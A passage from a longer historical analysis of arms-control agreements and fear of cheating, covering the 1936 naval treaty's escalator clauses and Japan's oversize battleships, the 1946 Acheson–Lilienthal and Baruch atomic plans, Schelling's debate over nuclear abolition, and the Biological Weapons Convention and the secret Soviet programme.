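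Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued.

### Japan's departure

Japan objected to its smaller share of total tonnage. At talks in London in 1934 it threatened to end the Washington Treaty. According to The World War II Multimedia Database, Britain offered a "face-saving" preamble recognising every country's right to naval equality, together with an agreement on future building. Japan gave formal notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In January 1936 it walked out of the conference meant to produce a replacement.

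Fear that others were secretly cheating played little part in this decision. Japan could not match the American navy in numbers, so it had a strong reason to build individually more powerful ships. A Japanese navy spokesman similarly said in February 1938 that countries with smaller resources had a greater need for special classes of warship, and so for secrecy, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Japanese planners also expected the United States to be slow to respond, because a battleship with 18-inch guns would probably be too wide for the locks of the Panama Canal.

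### The treaty of 1936 and its exits

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship but did not limit the number of battleships. The tonnage limit applied to a ship's weight when ready for sea, with its crew and ammunition but without fuel.

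The treaty had no inspectors, but it gave the signatories early notice of each other's plans. Each year, every signatory had to tell the others what it intended to build. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send them the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to wait another four months. The treaty also banned new battleships of less than 17,500 tons until 1943. Since cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons, this left a wide gap between the two types.

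The new limit on guns was 14 inches. The maximum would return to 16 inches for everyone if any party to the Washington Treaty, in practice Japan or Italy, had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

Article 25 provided a different kind of exit from the tonnage limit. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any signatory could exceed them as far as it thought its own security required. It first had to tell the other signatories exactly what it planned and why. The signatories would then try to agree on the smallest possible departure from the limits. Three months after the first notice, every signatory would be free to exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

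Article 25 left the signatories to decide whether a non-signatory had built such a ship, and it set no standard of proof. It did not apply to violations by signatories. Article 26 covered other developments that affected a country's security, but allowed changes only to the current year's building programme. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942 and, apart from a wartime clause, had no general right of withdrawal.

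Diplomats called such provisions escalator clauses. The 1930 treaty already had one, and Japan used it in 1936 to keep more submarines than its quota allowed. This exception applied only to submarines. American officials did not dispute Japan's right to use the clause, and records at the State Department's Office of the Historian show that they even thanked the Japanese for resolving the question this way. Some AI developers have since written comparable exceptions into their safety policies.

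### One refusal ends the 14-inch limit

By January 1937 Japan was the only major naval power still opposed to the 14-inch limit. The Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* lists Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union among those that had accepted it, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Britain asked Japan to treat the matter as more a political question than a technical one. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1937), reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* that Japan answered that it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on the number. Japan gave its final refusal on 27 March, five days before the deadline, and the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, announced it to Parliament (Hansard, 1937).

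The maximum gun size went back to 16 inches without any evidence about what Japan was building. The United States tried once more to save the lower limit, but failed. Another telegram at the Office of the Historian shows that in June 1937 it told the other naval powers that President Roosevelt would keep to 14 inches if they did, but that he had to decide soon.

Britain suffered most from the change. It had pressed for smaller guns, largely to save money, and had begun its new battleships early. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the first two ships of the *King George V* class had 14-inch guns because of the expected limit. Changing the guns later would have caused long delays, and all five ships of the class carried 14-inch guns. American designers had planned ahead in case the limit lapsed. They replaced the twelve 14-inch guns of the *North Carolina* class with nine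 16-inch guns, although the ships kept armour designed to resist 14-inch shells.

### The questions to Japan in 1938

By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was also exceeding the tonnage limit. A member of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, while Time magazine mentioned 46,000. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States sent separate notes to Tokyo, asking for an answer by 20 February. Eden told Parliament that the three countries would resume their freedom of action unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded (Hansard, 1938).

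Japan refused on 12 February, arguing that sharing information about ships would not lead to fair disarmament without limits on numbers (reply excerpted on ibiblio). Eden told Parliament that Japan had also declined to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns (Hansard).

The refusal was weak evidence that Japan was building oversize ships, because Japan might well have refused even if it was building nothing above 35,000 tons. It had not signed the treaty and had no duty to answer. An official of the Japanese Admiralty told reporters that an assurance would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system", according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. An earlier American report from Tokyo, in the Office of the Historian's collection, had warned that the Japanese government must not seem to yield to foreign pressure over its navy.

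Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, wrote on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversize ship. France had not been able to establish the facts either. According to a telegram at the Office of the Historian, a French diplomat in London warned the British and Americans about how a first departure from the limits would affect countries that still observed them.

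*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records the disagreement inside the American government. The navy wanted the United States to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship, even though it planned to exceed them only for battleships. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, wanted to act together with Britain and lift the limits only for ships that the United States meant to build. He also thought the Americans could not certify that Japan had broken the limits, so he preferred Article 26. That article posed a difficulty because it dealt with a single year's building programme, but Hull was prepared to read it as covering the size of ships as well.

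Hull eventually agreed to use Article 25. The treaty required an oversize ship before the clause could be invoked, and the governments inferred one from Japan's silence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed saying that Japan's refusal to give information left the signatories "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain used similar reasoning in its note invoking the clause around the end of March, as Papers Past reported.

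### The argument over a new ceiling

The signatories still had to decide how far to depart from the old limit. Hull had said in March that the United States did not want any upper limit. At a meeting in London on 12 April, the French replied that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build larger ships. Lord Chatfield, the head of the British navy, argued that even a high limit was better than none. Britain also had naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and would have to tell both what it planned to build. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported these arguments to Washington in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*.

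The British arguments had some effect. On 3 May Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, with guns still at 16 inches, but said he could go no lower. When the British asked again for a smaller figure, Hull offered them a choice between 45,000 tons and no limit. He added that the United States had agreed to a ceiling largely because of their arguments.

Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol setting the 45,000-ton limit on 30 June 1938, and Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day. According to Hansard, the British government told Parliament that it had wanted a lower limit, would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped other European navies would do the same. *New Battleships*, in Papers Past, reported that France planned to stay at 35,000 tons as long as no European country except Britain went higher.

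A right to match could thus spread to countries with no direct interest in Japan. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Size of Battleships* (1938) reported that a German newspaper close to Hermann Göring had hinted in April that Germany could build 42,000-ton ships if Britain did so first. However, a British comment in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938) said that larger American battleships gave Britain no reason to follow, because war between the two countries had long been inconceivable.

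### What Japan was building

Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before it received the notes. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and had nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan laid the keel of its sister ship, the *Musashi*, in March 1938.

| | Displacement (tons) | Largest guns (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Washington limit, 1922 | 35,000 | 16 |
| London limit, 1936 | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if Japan or Italy refused |
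| Reports about Japan, early 1938 | 43,000–46,000 | |
| Protocol of June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | about 64,000 | 18.1 |
| *Lion* class (Britain, never finished) | about 40,000 | 16 |
| *Iowa* class (United States) | about 45,000 | 16 |

The signatories were right that Japan was building above the limit, but they badly underestimated the excess. The *Yamato* exceeded 35,000 tons by about 29,000, and the figures given in Parliament and *Time* accounted for only about a third of that. The Admiralty had been right in 1932 that spies would hear of a large violation, but they did not learn how large it was. Secrecy may also have limited the response. If the Americans had known about the 18.1-inch guns, they might not have agreed to stay at 16 inches.

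Hull wrote that the 45,000-ton figure came from a study of American needs. The *Iowa* class used most of the additional 10,000 tons for speed, reaching about 33 knots compared with 27 for the preceding American class, and carried the same number of 16-inch guns. Britain designed the *Lion* class with 16-inch guns and began two in 1939, but stopped work after war broke out. Neither country built a close equivalent of the *Yamato*, although its long building time gave them time to react before it entered service in December 1941.

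### Did the clauses preserve restraint or undo it?

The signatories may have accepted limits without Japan only because they knew they could match it if necessary. In the worked example of a trust dilemma, a party crossed once it put the chance of cheating above 1/3. If a right to match raises the payoff for being left behind from 0 to 3, the threshold rises to 2/3. According to Chatfield, the American delegation had supplied the wording of Article 25, so the country with most to fear from Japan seems to have wanted a way out. Britain and the United States then kept their new battleships to 35,000 tons while reports about Japan accumulated.

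It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the clauses. Japan had already left, and Christopher Hall's 1982 Oxford thesis on British and American naval policy dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. Cost also gave Britain a reason to keep ships small, regardless of the clauses.

On the opposing reading, the clauses turned suspicion into permission to build. The events of March 1938 support this, since Hull and the French both admitted that they lacked proof and the signatories went ahead anyway. The suspicion was correct, but that does not make the procedure reliable, because the same reports and Japan's silence would have released the signatories from the limit even if Japan had been building ships of 35,000 tons.

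Japan started designing the *Yamato* in 1934, before the London treaty existed, so the treaty's escalator clauses cannot have provoked the design. A Japanese admiral, in Papers Past's *Japanese Navy*, nevertheless said that the treaty was defective and was the real cause of the new warship building, and that blaming Japan was a trick.

The release under Article 25 was also far from automatic. Almost five months passed between the notes to Tokyo and the protocol, and the duty to consult gave Britain and France time to talk the United States out of having no limit. The gun clause came much closer to being automatic. It had a fixed date and no provision for talks, and a single refusal removed a limit that all the other major naval powers had accepted. The treaty had set the higher maximum of 16 inches in advance, whereas the signatories had to negotiate the new tonnage limit. War broke out in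 Europe fourteen months after they signed the protocol, too soon to show whether the tonnage limit would have lasted.

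## The 1946 plan to ban the atomic bomb and the argument over abolition

When the United Nations took up atomic weapons in 1946, the United States had already dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, in August 1945, and was making more. A ban therefore had to take the bomb away from the United States, the only country that had it, and stop every other country from building one. A few hidden bombs could destroy several cities in a surprise attack, which an oversized battleship could not do.

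In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to study what safeguards the United States would need. The committee gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. They spent seven weeks visiting bomb plants and questioning experts. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) then proposed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

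### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first considered a simple ban but unanimously rejected it. Countries would have promised not to build bombs, and inspectors would have checked that they complied. A country that wants atomic power and one that wants atomic bombs both mine uranium, refine it, and build plants that produce plutonium or concentrate uranium-235. If all these steps are legal, then for most of their course the two programmes differ only in the countries' intentions, which inspectors cannot see.

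The consultants also doubted that an inspection agency could recruit enough good people. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The job would be dreary. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could not search sensibly for a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

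Some people wondered why a country that had agreed to give up the bomb would cheat. Barnard and colleagues answered that suspecting another country of cheating would give it a strong reason to start secret work. This trust dilemma led them to look for a ban that would give countries less reason to suspect each other.

### An owner for everything dangerous

Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so every route to a bomb depends on it. The consultants proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium mines, run all plants that made bomb material in quantity, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do all other nuclear work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors.

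Under a simple ban on the bomb, inspectors who found a uranium mine would have to work out what the ore was for. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, only an international authority could open uranium mines, so a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light". Civilian and military mines would still look the same, but inspectors would not need to tell them apart, because both would be illegal.

The plan was weaker where it let countries run their own power reactors, which the consultants expected to supply up to half of all atomic power. These reactors would use "denatured" fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 treated so that it could not readily be made to explode. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,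 a study of the early attempts to control the bomb, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible.

Secret sites were another difficulty. The consultants thought that a whole bomb programme, from mine to weapon, would be too large to hide. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions.

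### What would happen if a country seized a plant

The authority's plants had to be on some country's territory, and its guards could not hold off that country's army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize those on theirs and would be no less able to arm themselves.

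The consultants also wanted to delay any military advantage a country could gain from a seizure. The authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economically possible and choose less dangerous plant designs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. Other countries would notice the seizure immediately, giving them nearly all of that year as warning.

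If another country cheated, a country that had kept the ban would therefore have had plants, material and about a year to respond, which would have reduced its loss from being left behind. But every country with a plant would also have had a permanent hedge.

### Who would go first

In 1946 the main atomic plants were all in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other countries could find security only in America's peaceful intentions or in secret atomic work of their own. The plan would end this imbalance, but only in stages. The authority would first take control of the world's uranium supplies and later take over American production plants. It would need to know how to build a bomb only at the last stage.

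The plan did not fix a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by a year. The consultants assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, which Soviet leaders could read as a warning.

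President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

Baruch's best-known change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, possibly including atomic attack, and to stop any country from blocking it with a Security Council veto. The original plan had relied on openness and cooperation instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Acheson and other critics thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote, and no voting rule would make them fight if they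 were unwilling. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

Baruch's change to the order of steps probably mattered more. He wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, similarly objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

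Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only inspect or license. This weakened the original plan's clearest danger signal, because a mine that the authority didn't run could now be legal.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order of concessions:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
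|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous activities** | The international authority | The authority, except for mining and refining | Individual countries |
| **What happens first** | The authority takes control of uranium | A survey of Soviet resources | Countries ban and destroy all atomic weapons |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At a late stage, with no date | At a late stage, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
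| **What follows a violation** | Other countries can take countermeasures, including using plants on their own soil | Punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

The United States could not accept Gromyko's plan, and historians doubt that the Soviet government expected it to. They think the plan was meant as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to find out more about the American programme.

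In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was effectively a veto, because a ban without the Soviet Union would have been useless.

### The Soviet bomb

After August 1945, Stalin committed fully to building a bomb. During the negotiations, Soviet scientists were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They had help from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb. They also learned from an official American account of the wartime project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

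The Soviet test shows how little warning of cheating the United States would have had under a ban, given its intelligence at the time. No ban was in force, so the test itself was not cheating. It surprised most American military planners. One war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the American project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

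### How much fear of cheating explains

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Fear of cheating was one of them, because it made the American proposals so intrusive. The consultants had hoped international ownership would reduce the need for inspectors, but it would still have brought foreign geologists and engineers into the Soviet Union, and Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind.

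He also had military reasons to object. Inspectors would have found the mines and plants that an enemy would need to bomb, and some Americans openly favoured bombing them. Senior air force generals argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch plan. This is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off, since the inspected country had no bomb and the inspecting country did.

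Even so, a perfect and harmless way of detecting cheating would probably not have saved the plan. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race and thought he could catch up. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe, and they thought a monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda value.

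As long as they expected a long monopoly, many American officials seem to have preferred having the bomb alone to mutual restraint, so proof of Soviet honesty would not have persuaded them to give it up. The Soviet Union was already behind, and accepting the American order of steps would have meant staying behind until the last stage and trusting the United States to reach it.

The American monopoly on the bomb made it hard to agree on the order of steps. The Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy, which it could not recover once lost, while the United States could stop at any point and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement might have been possible if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. They also suggest that a less ambitious Stalin, or a successor who wanted better relations, might have helped. On this evidence, the monopoly and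 Stalin's aims explain more of the failure than fear of secret violations does.

The evidence about Stalin is thin, however, and comes partly from recollections. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This expectation may have reinforced Stalin's own ambitions, but he expected Truman to refuse openly to disarm, not to cheat in secret.

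Better information might even have made things worse by showing that the Soviet Union was racing to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. American overconfidence helped prevent a US attack on the Soviet Union, as did public weariness of war and the likelihood that the Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe in response.

### Schelling's case against zero

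The 1946 consultants wanted every major country to be able to make bombs if the system failed. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling thought such a world would be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. He raised the issue in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. He returned to it after four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2007 and President Obama endorsed the goal in 2009.

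Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that abolition would create "a nervous world". The United States, Russia, China and perhaps a dozen other countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, and plans to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Any crisis could start a race to rearm, and whoever finished first could coerce or attack the rest.

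Schelling started from the fact that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb. In 1939 no country had nuclear weapons, and within six years one had invented and used them. In *Who Will Have the Bomb?* (1976), he had asked whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device, really "had" the bomb. He thought the answer should be a schedule of how many weapons a country could produce and how soon, rather than a yes or no. He said Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but if India had given up its bombs in 2009, it might have needed a few weeks or less to replace them.

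None of Schelling's critics considered here disputes this premise, which means that a ban on nuclear weapons can change how long it takes a country to get a bomb but can't make getting one impossible. The disagreement is about the rest of his argument.

### Can countries hide bomb material?

Schelling thought that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a freezer, or at the bottom of a well to block its radiation, and that only a whistle-blower might expose it. Under a total ban, even one such cache could matter a great deal.

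Alex Bollfrass, a disarmament researcher at the Stimson Center, disagreed. He wrote in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. That would leave fewer suspects, but it would not help much if the two countries distrusted each other.

Technical evidence also favours Schelling. O'Hanlon (2010), a Brookings Institution scholar who supports nuclear disarmament with conditions, reports in the working paper *Thinking About Global Zero* that detectors can find well-shielded bomb material only from within a few dozen metres. Inspectors can visit suspicious sites, but they usually need a spy or defector to tell them where to look. Even a country that hid nothing could probably recover bomb material from the fuel or waste of its power stations within months.

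### Would governments assume the worst?

Schelling argued that even if no government was aggressive, a "responsible" one would make sure it had bomb material available in a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. Each would be matching only what it expected the others to do.

Bollfrass replied that Schelling had assumed today's rivalries would persist in a disarmed world, when countries could not have disarmed without first easing them. Countries would give up their weapons only after the United States and Russia had improved their relations and Europe had a more stable security system. They would also have set up stronger enforcement than the present Security Council provides, with a swift conventional military response to any violation. Governments would then be less eager to rearm and less afraid that a rival might.

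This is a good objection to imagining abolition tomorrow, but it is weaker as a claim about how long abolition would last, because relations good enough for signing a treaty may later deteriorate. Schelling asked, for example, what other countries would do if an American political party campaigned to leave the treaty. Bollfrass's argument also depends on a swift conventional response to violations, which he assumed would happen. Such a response to Russia or the United States would mean a major war, and the threat of one might not be credible.

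In the book chapter *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (Brookings, 2010), O'Hanlon argued that countries should push for a treaty only after largely settling most of the major disputes between powers, including those over Taiwan, Kashmir, and Russia's relations with Ukraine and Georgia. This condition avoids assuming good relations, but it may also postpone abolition indefinitely.

### Could the first few bombs decide a war?

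Schelling described several things the first country to rearm might do "in the interest of self-defense". It could bomb its enemy's nuclear facilities while continuing to rearm, demand that the enemy stop rearming and admit inspectors, or kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender.

Bollfrass thought this greatly overrated a handful of bombs. He relied on the writer Ward Wilson, who argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the South lost Atlanta and its capital, Richmond, but the war ended only when the Union surrounded the Southern armies.

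The years after 1945 partly support Bollfrass. The United States had a monopoly for four years but did not stop the Soviet bomb project or force the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, turned towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Schelling himself counted about eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them.

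But most of those wars did not threaten the survival of the nuclear-armed side, and it did not have to fear that its enemy was about to build a bomb too. Schelling was mainly worried about a major war between countries that could both rearm. The first to build a bomb might need only to destroy a few of the other's plants and laboratories, which is much easier than defeating an army. Wilson's argument about cities does not address that use of the bomb. Governments would also act on what they believed about the bomb, so an exaggerated view of its power could start a race to rearm as easily as a correct one.

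### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

The writer Jonathan Schell accepted that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would survive and argued that this would make abolition safer. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries dismantle their weapons but stay in an agreed state of readiness to rebuild them. If one country rearmed, the others would too, so it would gain nothing. In his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010), a study by a former American nonproliferation official, traces the idea to the 1946 plan to spread the authority's plants among countries.

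Schell's proposal attacks the premise that the first to rearm can coerce the others. Whether it succeeds depends on how long the first country has bombs while its rival has none. Suppose that each of two countries needs 12 months to rebuild, and that the second starts as soon as it detects the first, two months after the first began. The first would have bombs after 12 months and the second after 14, which leaves a gap of two months. The table shows what happens if they prepare to rebuild faster:

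| Months the first country needs | Months the second country needs | Warning time after detection | Months in which only the first has bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If only one country halves its rebuilding time, it gets a gap of eight months instead of two. Its rival can restore the balance by doing the same, but then both have only four months of warning instead of ten. Each country therefore has a reason to keep its factories and staff more ready, even though both are safer if neither does. Schell wanted an agreement to define the permitted state of readiness, which could prevent this competition if each side could verify that the other complied.

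A gap of two months could still be long enough for the first country to bomb its rival's factories. Deterrence between existing arsenals works because some weapons would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Schell's version would work only if the means of rebuilding survived. A country could protect them by hiding them, but inspectors would need to know where they were to verify the agreed level of readiness. An attacker could then use the inspectors' list of sites to choose targets.

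Schelling saw some promise in a related idea, that countries might make it known that they would promptly answer any rearmament with their own. He also suggested that countries in a crisis might agree to build small deterrent forces under the inspections already in place for disarmament. But he feared that a country might respond to its rival's rearmament by rushing to build a weapon and using it on the rival's nuclear facilities. Schell's reply therefore works against a slow and visible breakout, but not against a country that expects to build a weapon and strike before its rival can rearm.

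Ford concluded that deterrence through the ability to rebuild may be more useful for reducing arsenals than for eliminating them. A 1993 RAND Corporation study, for example, had suggested that major powers could keep a few weapons and the capacity to build many more. A country that broke such an agreement would still face a rival with bombs, so it would not gain the advantage that worried Schelling most.

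### Rules for rearming

O'Hanlon agreed with Schell that countries should be able to rebuild, but he wanted a treaty to state when they could. His proposals would let a country withdraw temporarily if another country violated the treaty or if it strongly suspected a violation. It could also rearm against an advanced biological weapon or an extremely threatening build-up of conventional forces.

Under O'Hanlon's plan, a country that wanted to rearm would have to present its case to the Security Council and to a "contact group" of states with differing political views, which could examine secret intelligence and give an independent opinion. For the United States, the group might include Brazil and India as well as close allies. Neither body could stop the country from rearming. O'Hanlon also wanted the United States to declare that it would rearm in self-defence in an extreme case even if the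 Security Council rejected its evidence. It would keep dormant facilities at a place such as Los Alamos so that it could build a modest number of warheads within months.

These rules weaken the argument that a responsible government must prepare in secret because it expects every other government to do so. If countries may openly keep some means of rebuilding weapons, a rival that finds those means has less reason to suspect a breakout. A government with a legal way to respond might also be less tempted to hide material.

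The use of Article 25 of the 1936 battleship treaty shows a weakness in the proposal. The signatories invoked it without convincing evidence, and they had time to negotiate a new limit because battleships took years to build. If a country could rebuild nuclear weapons in a few months, talks as long as those of 1938 would use up most or all of its rival's warning time. A rival that feared being attacked first would have good reason to start rebuilding its own weapons before the contact group gave its opinion.

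## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Nobody has tried the ban that Schelling and his critics were arguing about, but governments have tried banning biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. By 2025 it had 190 members, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The convention forbids members to develop or own biological weapons but lets them study the same germs for defence. The Soviet Union signed at the outset and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme.

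### Why the United States gave up its weapons first

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American programme with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah, and a factory in Arkansas that filled bombs and spray tanks. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons and said the United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

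Nixon had asked Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to review the subject. Kissinger consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing such weapons. The National Security Council then overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need them, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

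Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, as *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology points out. But the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons, which work at once and do not depend on the wind.

Germ weapons might have been worth more to poorer countries, and American planners may have feared that hostile ones would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, Nixon wanted to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth the effort, a message that Issues in Science and Technology calls misleading. Criticism at home and abroad of the use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam gave him another reason to renounce the weapons.

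In the worked example of a trust dilemma, a party got 4 if both sides crossed the threshold and 0 if only its rival did. Suppose a nuclear arsenal raises the 0 to 5, because the party can deter a germ attack without germ weapons of its own. The party then does better by holding back whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival is honest, and 5 instead of 4 if the rival cheats. Nixon behaved like a player in that game when he gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union or asking for anything in return.

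### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had drafted a convention that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists support for it among Nixon's decisions. The British draft would have let the United Nations investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons, but the negotiators dropped that provision. Under the final text, a member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

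The United States could accept this because it would have disarmed anyway. It needed proof much less than a government that would disarm only if its rival did.

But the arrangement gave the Soviet Union little reason to comply. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the Convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that cheats can lose at most what the deal is worth to it. The Soviet Union received no reward for complying, and the United States was unlikely to rebuild weapons it considered unnecessary. A country with so little to lose may cheat even for a small expected gain.

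### One laboratory, two purposes

The Convention forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. It does not list forbidden germs or set a permitted quantity. It does not mention research, whereas the limits scientists have proposed for mirror bacteria do.

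The Admiralty could judge a battleship by its size, but the legality of a germ laboratory depends mainly on its owner's intent. Vaccine developers have to work with the germ the vaccine protects against. As Fluegel explains, the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which is being made. Quantity is a better guide, since a government would struggle to explain a stock large enough to fill bombs. But germs multiply, so a government can grow a small lawful sample into a large stock.

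In 2001, the press revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had also built a small germ factory from parts on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do it. The government called both projects defensive. Some arms control experts doubted that the bomblet was legal, because the treaty's clause on delivery weapons has no explicit exception for protective work. American officials would probably have treated the same projects in Russia as evidence of cheating.

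Biology has both features of Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", since military and civilian work look alike and the civilian economy uses the technology widely. Governments still managed to ban biological weapons, but only by leaving inspections out of the treaty.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012, divide it into two generations. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the first ran from 1928 to 1971 and relied on traditional methods of breeding germs. The second began just as governments were finishing the Convention and used the new science of genetic engineering.

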